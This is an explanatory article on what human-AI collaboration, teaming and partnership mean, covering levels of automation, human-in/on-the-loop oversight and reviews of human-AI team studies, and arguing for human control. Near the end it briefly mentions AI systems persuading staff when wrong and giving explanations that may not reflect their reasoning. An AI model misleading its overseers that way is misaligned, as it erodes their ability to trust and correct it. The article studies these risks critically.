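# Human-AI collaboration, partnership and teaming: what the terms mean, and the case for human control over full automation

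## What lies between using a tool and full automation?

Human-AI collaboration is the joint work of people and an AI system on a task. Writers also call it "partnership" or "teaming", and the older literature uses "symbiosis", "augmentation" and "human-autonomy teaming". These terms all cover the range between an ordinary tool, which does nothing until a person uses it, and full automation, in which a system makes and carries out a decision that no person approves or can stop in time. Within that range, people and machines can divide the work and the authority to decide in many ways. A word like "partner" doesn't specify which division a given hospital, bank or air force has chosen, but engineers have had more exact terms for this since the 1970s.

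### The ten levels of automation

The vocabulary comes from underwater robotics. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied undersea machines that a person controls from a distance. Nobody at the time knew how to build a robot that could do such work entirely by itself, as Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) recount in their critical retrospective, *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*. Sheridan and Verplank therefore set out the designs that stopped short of full automation. They also described supervisory control, in which a person hands tasks to a machine and then monitors it.

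Their table filled three pages. Most later writers use a condensed ten-line list from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). Each step on this kind of scale is a level of automation. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review by the US National Academies, defines a level of automation as the amount of control or authority a system has over a given task.

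In an invented case that illustrates the scale, a radiologist (a doctor who reads medical images) works with a system that reads the same chest scans. One scan shows a small spot on the lung. The hospital can leave it alone, repeat the scan in three months, or book a biopsy, in which a doctor removes a little tissue for testing.

| Level | The computer's part | The scan with the spot |
|---|---|---|
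| 1 | Gives no help | The radiologist reads the scan and chooses alone |
| 2 | Offers the full set of options | The system lists all three next steps |
| 3 | Cuts the set to a few | It lists only the repeat scan and the biopsy |
| 4 | Suggests one option | It recommends the biopsy |
| 5 | Acts on its suggestion if the person approves | It books the biopsy once the radiologist clicks "approve" |
| 6 | Gives the person limited time for a veto, then acts | It books the biopsy at noon unless the radiologist cancels first |
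| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | It books the biopsy and sends the radiologist a notice |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | It books the biopsy; the radiologist learns of it if she asks |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it so decides | It books the biopsy, and its own rules settle whether a notice goes out |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | It books the biopsy, and the radiologist has no part in the matter |

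Levels 5 and 6 differ in what happens when the human doesn't respond. At level 5, "the computer executes that suggestion if the human approves", while at level 6 it "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". Suppose an emergency keeps the radiologist away from her desk all morning. At level 5, the patient's biopsy isn't booked until the radiologist returns and approves it. At level 6, the computer books it at noon, when the time to veto runs out.

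The length of the veto period also matters. In the 1978 version, which Johnson and colleagues excerpt, the computer informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it", but by 2000 this had become a restricted time. A radiologist can use her veto if she has two hours to object to a single booking, but with ten seconds for each of two hundred bookings she cannot look at the scans, so the arrangement is full automation in practice.

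Levels 7 to 10 are full automation by the definition above. At level 7, however, the system books the biopsy before it notifies the radiologist, but the procedure may be a week away and the radiologist can still ring the clinic to cancel it. The hospital has then fully automated the booking but not the biopsy. Any claim about a system's level therefore needs to specify which decision it refers to.

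### Four stages that designers can automate separately

A single number for the level of automation is often too coarse, because dealing with a scan involves several jobs. Parasuraman and colleagues separated four functions, each of which can have its own level: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting on the choice. In one hospital, the system might fetch the patient's old scans, line them up with the new one and measure how fast the spot has grown without help, then leave the choice and the booking to the radiologist. In another, the radiologist might do all the reading herself while software turns her conclusion into appointments and letters. Both hospitals are partly automated, but only the first uses software to analyse the scan, which could matter to a patient worried about machines making medical judgements.

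Parasuraman and colleagues urge this care because automation changes what people do as well as relieving them of work. Experiments with simulated tasks support this view. The National Academies committee concludes from them that AI is most useful, and least likely to cause trouble, when it helps people understand a situation, particularly by combining large and varied sets of data. Recommending a choice can also be worthwhile if people can easily see the basis for the recommendation, although it may bias them. People are least able to cope with a system's errors when it covers a whole function, from collecting the data to carrying out the action.

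The level of automation can also change from one minute to the next. Engineers call automation adaptive when the system sets the level and adaptable when the operator does. The committee's example of adaptive automation is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on American fighter aircraft, which takes the controls for a few seconds when a crash into terrain is imminent. It has saved several lives, but it may also make pilots complacent. Operators have generally performed better, with a lighter workload, when they set the level themselves, though the committee cautions that few studies have compared the two. An operator can also become too busy to change the level when it matters.

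### In, on and out of the loop

Lawyers, soldiers and software companies rarely use the numbered levels. They talk about a "loop", the cycle of taking in information, deciding, acting and looking at the result. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. Level 5 is the standard case, and at levels 1 to 4 the person does even more. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene, as at level 6. When no person can intervene in time, people are out of the loop.

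Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, also use "out of the loop" to describe a person who is supposed to be monitoring a machine but has lost track of what it is doing. The National Academies committee attributes this to lapses of vigilance, misjudged trust, poor feedback from the system, and people's tendency to disengage when a machine does most of the work. A radiologist who approves two hundred recommendations in an afternoon without opening the images is out of the loop in this sense, even if hospital procedure defines the radiologist's role as in the loop.

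People who supervise from on the loop are especially likely to lose track of what the system is doing. The committee expects them to have low awareness and their attention elsewhere while a highly automated system is running normally, and it points out that a clearer display helps only after something has made them look at it. Lisanne Bainbridge identified the underlying difficulty in "Ironies of Automation" in 1983.

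### Objections to the scale

Sheridan and Verplank limited their table of ten levels, in its title, to "a single elemental decisive step", but researchers went on to apply it to whole teams of people and machines. Johnson and colleagues quote Sheridan as later saying that people had taken the published levels more seriously than he and Verplank expected.

Some of their objections concern the order of the levels. A system at level 3 ranks low because it only shortens a list of options. But if the radiologist has no other way to learn what the options were, shortening the list gives the system a good deal of power over the result. A system that drops the biopsy from the list may affect the patient more than one that recommends a biopsy and waits for approval.

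Johnson and colleagues also find two meanings in the word "autonomy". One is self-sufficiency, the ability to do a job without help, which they illustrate with a robot vacuum cleaner. The other is self-directedness, or freedom from outside control. The scale does not distinguish the two. Johnson and colleagues describe a machine that can find the options, select one and start the action, but does so only when a person requests or approves each step. It is fully autonomous in the first sense but not at all in the second. Any machine is also fully autonomous if the task is small enough, so a machine has no fixed degree of autonomy apart from a particular task and situation.

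According to the National Academies committee, the human-factors researchers David Kaber and Mica Endsley defend the scale against the charge that it is unscientific and useless. They argue that its levels give "semi-autonomous" a definite meaning and let experimenters connect a design to measured effects on workload and awareness. They add that the level can change while a system runs, and that designers must decide how much to automate in any case.

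The scale still works for identifying who can block a decision, and the difference between approving a decision and failing to veto it holds despite the criticism. The scale is much weaker as a description of a working relationship, especially with AI agents, which carry out several steps and act on other systems. An agent might open a patient's record, request an old scan from another hospital, draft a report and book the biopsy. That takes many elemental steps, and each could sit at a different level of the scale.

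Johnson and colleagues wanted designers to start from interdependence, the degree to which each member's work depends on what the others do. Some interdependence is hard, as when the system cannot book until the radiologist approves. Some is soft, where the job could go ahead without the help but goes better with it. In the clinic, that help might be a warning that the image is blurred, or word from the radiologist that she is running late. Johnson and colleagues thought that attention to soft interdependence separates great teams from good ones, but this was their own observation and they had no trial to support it. They expected software and robots to become "less like tools and more like teammates", an expectation with a long history.

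### From symbiosis to copilot

The American psychologist Licklider took the title of *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) from biology. He wanted people and computers to work together as closely as the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The tree cannot reproduce without the insect, which depends on the tree for food. The computers of his day worked slowly and solved only problems that somebody had fully worked out beforehand. He imagined a commander who formulates a problem one day, spends the next with a programmer, and receives a 20-foot sheet of numbers the following week, after the battle is over.

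He had some evidence that working more closely with computers would help. In 1957 he kept a record of his own working hours and found that he spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, by finding information, calculating and plotting graphs. At one point he spent hours converting the results of six experiments into a comparable form, and then needed only seconds to see what he wanted to know. He was the only subject, and he admitted that the sample was inadequate.

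Two years later the engineer Douglas Engelbart published "Augmenting Human Intellect" (1962). He wanted to increase a person's capability "to approach a complex problem situation", and then to understand and solve it, as quoted in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026), a review of sixty years of such ideas. He treated a person as a unit with language, artifacts (including the computer), methods and training, and thought engineers should develop all of these in step. In 1968 he gave a famous demonstration of other artifacts, including the mouse and hypertext. His word "augmentation" has since come to mean using AI to extend what a person can do while the person keeps the task.

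Tong traces a lasting division to this pair. He thinks Engelbart wanted a tool that people control, while Licklider wanted a colleague, a "co-equal" partner. Licklider's text supports only part of this reading. He did write of a partnership, and he distinguished it from older machinery that merely extended the human arm or eye. He also expected the human and computer contributions to blend so thoroughly in many operations that an observer could hardly separate them. But his sentence about thinking with a computer as one thinks with a colleague comes right after the story of the lost battle, and it concerns how quickly and closely the two must interact, not whether they are equal in rank.

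The roles Licklider assigns are unequal, though each party depends on the other. People set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results, including the computer's contributions. The computer tests models against data, runs simulations, draws graphs and does the other routine work between decisions. It may evaluate a suggested course of action when there is enough basis for a formal statistical analysis. It may also attempt diagnosis and pattern-matching, as the scan-reading system does, but Licklider gives it "a clearly secondary status" in that work. On the later scale, this is heavy automation of gathering and analysing information, with decision-making automated to somewhere near level 4. Tong himself summarises the division of labour as "clear and complementary", which fits the text better than "co-equal".

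Licklider did not expect the arrangement to last. He wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years". He thought symbiosis was probably not the final form of complex technical systems, and he was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. A study group working on Air Force problems had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking by themselves before 1980. Licklider reckoned that this left perhaps five years to develop symbiosis and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen might be ten or 500. When he gave people the job of setting goals, he was therefore forecasting what machines could do, and he did not argue that people ought to keep the job once a machine could do it.

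Licklider did not think a system counted as symbiosis just because it included people. In some large control systems of the 1950s, the human operators mostly did whatever the engineers had found infeasible to automate. He called these systems "semi-automatic" rather than symbiotic.

In the following decades, designers thought mostly about how to divide tasks between people and machines, often using lists of what each does better. During the 1990s and 2000s, discussion shifted towards teams. Researchers proposed systems for "mixed-initiative interaction", in which either the person or the machine could start the next exchange and each contributed what it did best. An article in the same magazine series as Johnson and colleagues' article listed ten challenges for making automation a "team player". For example, people had to be able to direct the machine, see what it was doing and predict what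 it would do next. "Team player" here was a standard for how a machine should behave, and the machine was still subordinate because people could direct it.

"Human-autonomy teaming" came from aviation and defence research, where it meant teams that include a partly self-directed machine. Xu, Dainoff and colleagues (2021) explain in *Transitioning to human interaction with AI systems* why "autonomy" replaced "automation" in such phrases. They use "automation" for systems that do well-defined tasks by fixed rules and give predictable results. An aircraft's autopilot is an example, and pilots must take over in situations it was not designed for. An autonomous system built on AI can handle some situations its designers did not fully anticipate, and its results may vary. Kaber, whom they cite, complains that researchers often confuse the two and that the older scales were never about machines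 that form their own objectives.

Xu and colleagues describe the newer systems as "assistive tool + collaborative teammate", but they hold that a human must be the ultimate decision maker over both automated and autonomous systems. They searched ten years of literature and found about 890 related papers. Researchers had used many labels, including human-machine teaming, human-agent interaction and human-AI symbiosis, but Xu and colleagues judged that they were all studying how people interact with AI systems.

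Companies have since used words like these for their products. An aircraft's copilot is a trained pilot who can fly the plane and answers to the captain. In 2021 GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary that hosts software code, released a program named Copilot. It works at level 5, because it proposes lines of code that enter the file only if the programmer accepts them. "Coworker", a newer name for AI agents, suggests something that completes a task on its own and returns the finished work. Depending on the permissions the customer sets, such an agent may wait for approval at every step or act unsupervised.

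## What do "collaboration", "partnership" and "teaming" each claim?

All three terms describe joint work by people and AI systems. "Collaboration" refers to the joint activity itself. "Teaming" adds that each member has a role and depends on the others. "Partnership" suggests that the relationship lasts and that both sides have some standing in it. None of the terms specifies what the AI system may do on its own, so a hospital that uses any of them must still decide whether its scan-reading system recommends biopsies or books them.

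### Collaboration

Collaboration is the broadest of the labels, and researchers often define it loosely. *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way* (Berretta, Tausch and colleagues, 2023) reviews how several fields use such terms, and one paper it covers defines collaboration as human decision-makers and an AI system "working together". By that definition, the radiologist and the scan-reading system collaborate if the system measures the spot on the lung and she interprets the measurement, even if the system then books the biopsy without asking her.

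Robotics researchers distinguish collaboration from interaction. They define interaction as any action that involves another person or robot, so a nurse who steps aside for a delivery robot is interacting with it. Collaboration also requires a shared goal and some mutual help. Berretta and colleagues report one classification in which the human collaborator can be the robot's supervisor, peer or subordinate.

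Some researchers rank these relations by closeness, from coexistence through cooperation to collaboration. Berretta and colleagues place teaming at the far end, as collaboration with the greatest possible interdependence and a social bond, such as group cohesion. On this ranking every team collaborates, but a person can collaborate with a system without forming a team with it. In their review of human-AI teams, *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) also treated human-AI collaboration as a similar but distinct topic and left out papers about it.

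In studies of explainable AI (systems that give reasons for their output), "collaboration" usually comes with a rule that the AI offers a prediction or recommendation and the person makes the final decision. The researchers build that rule into their experiments, so a hospital manager who reads "collaboration" in a sales brochure cannot assume that the product follows it.

### Teaming

Most definitions of human-AI teaming come from psychologists' work on human teams. The National Academies committee quotes a 1992 definition by Salas and colleagues, in which a team is two or more people who interact dynamically, interdependently and adaptively towards a common goal that they value. Each member has a specific role and belongs to the team for a limited time.

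The National Academies committee then drops the requirement that every team member be a person. It notes that soldiers have long worked with dogs and other animals, and it accepts an AI system as a member "if it takes on roles and responsibilities and can function interdependently". A soldier may rely heavily on a helmet or a map, but the committee does not count these as teammates, because they have no interdependent capabilities and share no understanding with the soldier. It also excludes a group of people who each report separately to an officer and receive separate orders, because they do not work interdependently.

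Team members' roles can differ in the work they do and in their authority. For example, one person may fly a plane while another navigates, and the pilot may also be in command. The committee's concept of a team allows for a commander but does not determine who that is. In the committee's words, "control structure is independent of the team concept".

The committee formally defines a human-AI team as any combination of people and AI systems that must collaborate and coordinate to complete a task successfully. This definition, which comes from a 2007 paper by Cuevas and colleagues, is looser than the committee's discussion because it omits roles and only implies interdependence.

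Tom O'Neill, a psychologist at the University of Calgary, and his colleagues wanted a stricter definition of human-autonomy teaming for their 2022 review of 76 empirical studies. In *Future Directions in Human-Autonomy Teams Research*, a set of slides about the review, O'Neill says that writers had been using the term loosely and confusing automation with teams. Under the review's definition, one or more humans and one or more autonomous agents depend on each other in both activity and outcomes, and work together toward a common goal. Each human and each agent must also be "recognized as a unique team member occupying a distinct role on the team".

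The recognition requirement makes team membership depend partly on human attitudes. If one radiologist regarded a scan-reading system as a colleague and the doctor who covers for her regarded it as software, the system would be a team member only on the days she works, even though it does the same work every day. O'Neill concedes that the studies in the review did not always make clear whether participants saw the agent as a team member, though he thinks they probably did. The reviewers therefore could not check this part of their definition in every case.

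Berretta and colleagues thought that O'Neill's review paid too much attention to what the technology could do and too little to how team members support one another. They also disliked the word "autonomy" in the name, since it could refer to the autonomy of the human, the machine or the relationship between them. Their definition, which Hughes and Habli quote in full, describes teaming as a process between one or more humans and one or more AI systems that are at least partly autonomous. They act as team members "with unique and complementary capabilities" and work interdependently towards a common goal. Their roles adapt as the work goes on, so they must coordinate and communicate. They must also trust each other and share their intentions, awareness of the situation and mental models (their understanding of how the task and the team work).

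Few scan-reading systems would meet all of these conditions. For example, a program that measures every spot in the same way, whatever the radiologist is doing, does not adapt its role. But the conditions do not specify who chooses between the biopsy and the repeat scan.

Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021) share Berretta and colleagues' emphasis on trust and shared intentions. In *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, they argue that the social elements of human teams are also central to teams with machines. ISO 22989, an international standard for AI terminology, defines human-machine teaming so loosely that almost any AI program with a user would qualify: "integration of human interaction with machine intelligence capabilities", as quoted in Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Autonomy*.

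### Partnership

Researchers have done much less to define partnership. Licklider used the word in 1960 to describe an arrangement where people set the goals and judged the results. Berretta and colleagues found "human-AI partnership" and "collaborative partnership" in the papers on explainable AI, where the AI did not have equal authority and researchers mostly described it as an assistant, helper or adviser.

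In ordinary English, partners have an ongoing relationship and a recognised standing in it. Business partners, for example, may own a firm together, share its profits and be liable for its debts. Partnership differs from teaming most clearly in duration, since a team, as Salas and colleagues use the term, exists for a limited time. An emergency team can form, treat one patient and disband within an hour, but few people would call that a partnership.

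"Partnership" fits best when a radiologist has worked with the same system for several years. She has learned which harmless shadows it mistakes for tumours, and engineers have used her corrections to improve it. But the word can mislead, because a hospital that announces an "AI partnership" may mean its contract with the software's supplier, which, unlike the software, can make promises and pay compensation.

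### What the labels leave open

The table compares the labels as their definitions and ordinary use suggest, with the radiologist's clinic as the example.

| | Collaboration | Teaming | Partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared goal | Usually, at least for the task | Required, though members can also have narrower goals of their own | Implied, and often broad |
| Interdependence | Can be slight | Required | Implied, since both sides contribute |
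| Roles | Open | Distinct in most definitions | Open, though the word suggests similar standing |
| Duration | Often one task | Limited in the definition by Salas and colleagues | Lasting |
| Who decides | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Who answers for errors | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| In the clinic | The system measures the spot and the radiologist interprets it | The system compares old and new scans, she adds the patient's history, and neither can finish without the other | She uses the same system for years, and engineers improve it from her corrections |

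All three labels leave open who has authority, but they give different impressions. "Collaboration" suggests little about the arrangement. "Teaming" may seem more precise than it is, because a list of roles looks like a statement of who is in charge. "Partnership" is the most likely to suggest that the radiologist and the system have an equal say.

The National Academies committee reports general agreement among researchers that a human should be in charge of a human-AI team, because people are legally and morally responsible for their actions and work more effectively when they are engaged. This is a recommendation about how to run a team and isn't part of the definition of one. The committee lists arrangements that distribute authority very differently: a person supervising an AI helper, a person and an AI system working as equals, and an AI system that limits what the person can do, such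 as a program that stops the radiologist from ordering a scan above a set dose of radiation.

Suppose the system recommends a repeat scan in three months, the radiologist approves, and the spot turns out to be a cancer that a biopsy would have caught. Calling the two a team also does not settle whether the radiologist, the hospital or the manufacturer is liable. Hughes and Habli, who work on the safety of autonomous systems at the University of York, cite this as one reason to want better definitions. Another is that a regulator may approve a medical device and license a doctor separately, with no clear way to oversee what the two do together.

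The related term "augmentation" refers to AI's effect on a person's abilities, though some of the papers that Berretta and colleagues read also use it for people augmenting an AI system. "Hybrid intelligence" usually means a combination of human and machine abilities that achieves more than either could alone, often with each learning from the other. "Human-centred AI" is an approach to design that starts from people's needs, and it applies as readily to a tool as to a supposed teammate.

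### How autonomous must a teammate be?

O'Neill and his colleagues counted only autonomous agents as possible teammates. Stensrud (2023) quotes their definition of such an agent as a computer entity with "a partial or high degree of self-governance" in decision-making, adaptation and communication. That phrase does not correspond to a single level on the ten-level scale, but level 5 would be a natural minimum because it is the first at which the computer carries out a choice.

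If the minimum were level 5, a system that only recommends a biopsy, at level 4, would not be a teammate, however much the radiologist relied on it. It would become one if it booked the biopsy after she clicked "approve". She would still be in the loop, so a minimum at level 5 is compatible with human control. But higher up the scale, a system that books the biopsy unless she vetoes it has more self-governance, and so fits the description of a teammate better, while the radiologist has less control over the decision.

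In O'Neill's review, agents with more autonomy tended to produce better outcomes, which could encourage designers to move up the scale. But the review covered laboratory research, in which temporary teams of students did simulated tasks and mistakes had limited consequences. Teams that included an agent also tended to perform worse than all-human teams. A hospital therefore has little reason, based on these results, to let software book biopsies by itself.

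The National Academies committee avoids the tension by treating "how authority is distributed between the human and AI system" as a separate design choice. A hospital can then seek closer teamwork without giving the system more authority. It might improve how the system explains its measurements, or have the system warn the radiologist when an image is blurred, and leave every decision with her.

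Oak Ridge National Laboratory's scheme for assessing technologies uses "autonomy" to describe a technology's level of human-machine teaming, and draws on the six levels that engineers use for self-driving cars. A reader could easily conclude that a machine becomes more of a teammate as it needs less human help.

Some researchers call agents teammates even when the agents have little autonomy. *Teammates Instead of Tools* describes an experiment in which each participant monitored four "agent teammates" that looked for friendly, neutral and enemy targets. The researchers varied how much the agents did but called them teammates at every level. At level 1, the manual condition, the agents detected objects but did not help identify them. At level 4, the advice condition, they suggested what each object was. At level 5, they marked the type of target for the participant to confirm or change. At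 level 7, they marked it, and the participant could review the result and change it.

### Fifty-four experiments on human-AI teams

Hughes and Habli wanted to know what kinds of team researchers study under this name. They searched three databases of scientific papers for phrases beginning with "human AI team" and found 552 records from before April 2025. After they removed duplicates, books and similar items, 366 remained. Of these, 288 had the phrase in the title or keywords, and 261 of those were on the subject. They then removed five papers that used the phrase only as a keyword and four they could not obtain, which left 252.

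The next step removed 111 of the 252 papers (44%). Those papers used "human-AI teaming" only to refer to the performance of a system that included people and AI, and didn't describe how the two worked together.

Hughes and Habli also excluded papers about building AI systems, which left 119. Of these, 57 reported experiments, but four of the 57 had no AI in the experiment. The remaining 53 papers formed the sample. One of them reported two studies, so the analysis covers 54 studies.

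To sort the studies, Hughes and Habli borrowed a scheme that psychologists had published in 2012 for classifying human teams. It has seven types of task, such as advising others, managing others and solving problems with a definite answer. It also describes the team as a whole, and four of these descriptions determined the clusters:

- Interdependence is pooled if members contribute without interacting, sequential if one must act before another can, reciprocal if two members go back and forth, and intensive if everyone works together as a unit.
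- Roles are functional if members could not swap them, and divisional if each member could do every part.
- Leadership can lie with an outside manager, stay with one designated member, rotate between members, or be distributed among several members at once.
- Communication can pass through a central member (hub-and-wheel), move up and down a hierarchy (chain), or run freely between all members (star).

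The scheme also covers how long a team lasts and whether its members are in the same place. Hughes and Habli recorded both but did not use them to form the clusters, because they had to reinterpret both for software. For example, they took "long term" to mean that people would probably do the task repeatedly in real life.

Five combinations occurred in at least three studies each, and together they cover 42 of the 54.

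| Type of team | Members | Interdependence | Roles | Leadership | Communication | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | One person, one AI | Sequential | Functional | Designated | Chain | 18 |
| Ad hoc dependency | Three or more | Intensive | Functional | Distributed | Star | 11 |
| Ad hoc forced dependency | One person, one AI | Reciprocal | Functional | Designated | Chain | 6 |
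| Paired equanimity | One person, one AI | Reciprocal | Divisional | Distributed | Star | 4 |
| Group equanimity | Three or more | Intensive | Divisional | Distributed | Star | 3 |

In the largest cluster, one person typically takes advice from one AI system and then decides alone. The AI had an advisory task in 15 of the 18 studies. In one study, the AI suggested what a photograph showed and the person chose the final label. In another, people estimated the price of a house, saw the AI's estimate and then adjusted their own. A few studies are less typical, such as one using a game in which the player positions a computer-controlled teammate that then fights monsters.

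Ad hoc dependency teams are closer to what most people would call a team. In one study, an AI navigator worked with a human pilot and a human photographer to take reconnaissance pictures. In a simulated hospital, four people diagnosed and treated a patient with an AI system that suggested diagnoses and ventilated the patient automatically. In the forced dependency teams, neither the person nor the AI could finish the task alone. In a cooking game, for example, each controlled different steps.

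"Equanimity" here seems to mean that members do the same job. The pairs included a person and an AI that played together in *Rocket League*, a video game of football played with cars. In one of the group studies, three or four people and an AI each answered quiz questions and then tried to reach a consensus.

A radiologist who approves or rejects the system's recommendations works in the first type of team. If she and three other doctors discussed a difficult case while the system supplied measurements to all of them, the team would be closer to the second type. The hospital could not necessarily apply findings about one to the other. Hughes and Habli similarly argue that findings about how a *Rocket League* pair shares leadership would be hard to apply where one person makes every final decision.

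The counts confirm that the word "team" indicates little about who has authority. Of the 42 clustered studies, 24 had one designated leader and 18 distributed leadership among the members. Across all 54 studies, people managed others in 20 and advised in four, while AI systems managed in two and advised in 32. Most researchers who write about human-AI teams have therefore not put the AI in charge.

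"Leadership" in this scheme also means more than the right to approve a decision. Hughes and Habli say the *Rocket League* pair has distributed leadership because either player can take control of the ball, and the reconnaissance team has it because each member leads part of the work. A patient could not tell from either description whether a doctor could stop a booking.

The first author alone screened and categorised the papers, so the classification depends on one person's judgement. Hughes and Habli published the full list of papers and categories so that others can check it. Their search also missed papers that used only older names such as "human-autonomy teaming". The sample leans heavily towards games and simple classification tasks, and 34 papers study just one person and one AI. The National Academies committee accepts that two members can technically form a team, but notes that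 research on human teams usually deals with three or more.

A strict reading of the definition by Berretta and colleagues would exclude 25 studies, or 46 per cent of the total. The AI assistants in 18 of them look more like tools than team members, and the equanimity teams in the other seven lack unique roles. Hughes and Habli leave open whether the definition is wrong or researchers apply it too freely. They offer a checklist of twelve questions for describing a team in future papers, including questions about its size, goal and leadership structure and the role of each member. None of the questions covers who can overrule whom or who is responsible for errors.

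### Where writers use the labels as synonyms

Berretta and colleagues searched more broadly than Hughes and Habli. When looking for papers on teaming, they accepted "collaboration", "cooperation", "symbiosis", "alliance" and "partner" as alternatives to "team". The search returned 1,963 records, of which they judged 364 relevant. They analysed how these papers shared references, then examined 45 of the best-connected ones. Thirteen of the 45 had the strongest links across the field, so the reviewers hoped to find a common understanding of teaming in them. Only four of the 13 tried to define their term, and none focused on distinguishing teaming from related terms. One of the 13, about AI for software engineers, used "partnership", "team" and "collaboration" for the same kind of work.

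Other texts also switch between the labels. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a review of the field, defines human-AI teaming as "collaborative work between humans and AI to achieve shared goals". *The machine as a partner* presents a method for designing human-machine teaming and discusses ways to measure the "collaboration". An article in Air & Space Forces Magazine about uncrewed aircraft praises "manned-unmanned collaboration", then calls it a "partnership", and in the next sentence says the aircraft should "team" with fighters and bombers. None of these changes in wording indicates a change in who controls the aircraft or the machine.

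Berretta and colleagues mention the "jangle fallacy", psychologists' term for mistaking one thing for two because it has two names. Because of it, a researcher who searches for "teaming" can miss relevant work on "collaboration". Hughes and Habli's findings suggest the opposite risk, that readers will treat very different arrangements as the same because they share a name.

Terms that seem to specify human oversight can also be used inconsistently. Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *Preposition Salad*, argue that academia, government and industry have not clearly defined how people should oversee AI systems or collaborate with them. They say inconsistent use of terms such as "human-in-the-loop" and "human-AI teaming" causes confusion about what kind of oversight a writer intends. "On the loop", for example, usually means that a person can step in, but the National Academies glossary applies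 it to systems that work too fast, or handle too much, for anyone to intervene before an error occurs. The person may only be able to switch the system off or change its behaviour afterwards. If a hospital promised to keep a radiologist "on the loop", it could mean that she can stop a mistaken booking, or only that she can act after one to prevent another.

Van Tuijn and colleagues describe Team Design Patterns, diagrams that can make such an arrangement explicit by mapping how the members of a human-machine team divide roles, responsibilities and control. For the clinic, a diagram could show that the system measures the spot and recommends a next step, that only the radiologist can approve a biopsy, and that nothing happens while she is away.

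## Is AI a teammate or a tool?

Current AI systems can do some of what a teammate does, such as responding to corrections and reporting progress, but they cannot be held accountable for the result and appear to have nothing to lose if it is bad. Most researchers who prefer the term "teammate" want designers to give AI more of a teammate's abilities. Those who prefer "tool" think that what AI lacks matters more, or that comparing it to a colleague does harm.

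The two sides are often answering different questions. *Emerging Scholars' Showcase* describes a debate over whether technological agents "can, should and may" count as team members. A machine might be capable of teamwork even though designers would do better to build something simpler. Calling the machine a "teammate" might also be unfair to somebody, however well it works.

### What a team player must do

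*Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) starts from how people coordinate when they work together. Their agreement to work together is usually tacit, and they use small signals to show that they are still taking part. For example, a radiologist who tells a surgeon "give me ten minutes with this one" lets him know that she is still working on the case.

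To join a team, Klein and colleagues argue, a machine must be predictable, take direction and help maintain common ground, which is what the members know and assume together. Suppose the supplier of the hospital's scan-reading system lowers the size at which it flags a spot, and nobody tells the radiologist. She may mistake a sudden run of warnings for a run of sick patients. Common ground has failed, even though the system measures as accurately as before. Klein and colleagues also want a machine to negotiate over goals and help manage people's attention, for instance by holding back a minor alert during an emergency.

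None of these requirements involves feelings, consciousness or equal rank, so engineers can test whether a machine meets them by watching what it does. But a tool can meet some of them just as well. A scalpel, for example, is highly predictable and goes where the surgeon directs it. A team player differs from a good tool mainly because it can interpret people and negotiate with them.

Language models have made that part easier. An agent built on one can take an instruction in ordinary English, ask what the radiologist meant, and describe its plan before it starts. But agents have also become harder to predict, which would make them hard to plan around as colleagues. Oren Etzioni, a former chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, complains in Communications of the ACM's *Can AI Make the Team?* that a chatbot can answer one question superbly and then give a terrible answer to a slight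 rewording of it. He also warns that its explanations may not reflect how it reached the answer.

### Teammates without equal authority

Some critics fear that people who treat AI as a teammate will lose control of it. Contributors to the National Academies review replied that teammates need not have equal authority, as Xu and Gao (2024) report in *Applying HCAI in Developing Effective Human-AI Teaming*. For example, a surgeon and a student can belong to the same operating team even though only the surgeon decides where to cut.

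Xu and Gao also want a human in charge, but they find the idea of AI as a teammate useful because designers can draw on more than three decades of research on teamwork. Their main example is the partly automated car, where the driver mostly supervises. They consider that role unsustainable and would rather have the driver and the car share the driving and a common awareness of the road. They admit that current AI systems are far from meeting the criteria for an effective teammate, and that their framework still needs validation. They also suggest that a smartphone could work as its owner's teammate, a use of the term so broad that very few things would still count as tools.

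The reply about unequal teams is sound as a point about meaning, but less reassuring about what happens when an organisation applies the idea. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) imagines a system that warns of machine faults and joins the staff meeting as a teammate. It would justify its warnings, propose solutions and discuss the options, while the staff negotiated whether it may also set the repair date and assign the repair team. Overseeing the system would become a critical discussion with it. Workers could then tell the system directly what they had learned, but a system that argues well could also persuade them when it is wrong. *AI as Teammate or Tool?* (Samu, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on decision support, describes a "fluency trap" in which trust often rises without decisions improving.

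Samu and colleagues find that current systems are largely passive, and think an active teammate would have to negotiate authority with people during the work. Kartik Talamadupula, head of AI at a company that sells software for "hybrid workforces", tells Communications of the ACM that a machine needs greater autonomy to be a true contributing member of a team, but that this requires trust and checks. He has a commercial interest in this view, but if his customers share it, calling a system a teammate becomes a reason to give it more authority, even though the definition of a team doesn't require that.

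### A colleague with nothing at stake

Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass argued in 2007 that robots were unlikely to succeed as teammates. They compared robots with the requirements for a successful team member identified in research on human teams, and concluded that robots lack humanlike mental models and a sense of self. A sense of self matters because team members sometimes put the group's needs before their own, which a machine without needs can't do. Groom and Nass expected people to find robots untrustworthy and to reject them from the team.

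In the 2025 editorial *Oil and Water*, Shah makes a similar case against calling AI a collaborator. He argues that a person who looks up a medical condition is uncertain and has something at stake, whereas an AI system optimises an objective that somebody else defined. He also argues that AI systems produce instant outputs with no process behind them. That isn't true of an AI agent that works through many steps and changes its plan on the way, though his point about stakes still applies to the agent.

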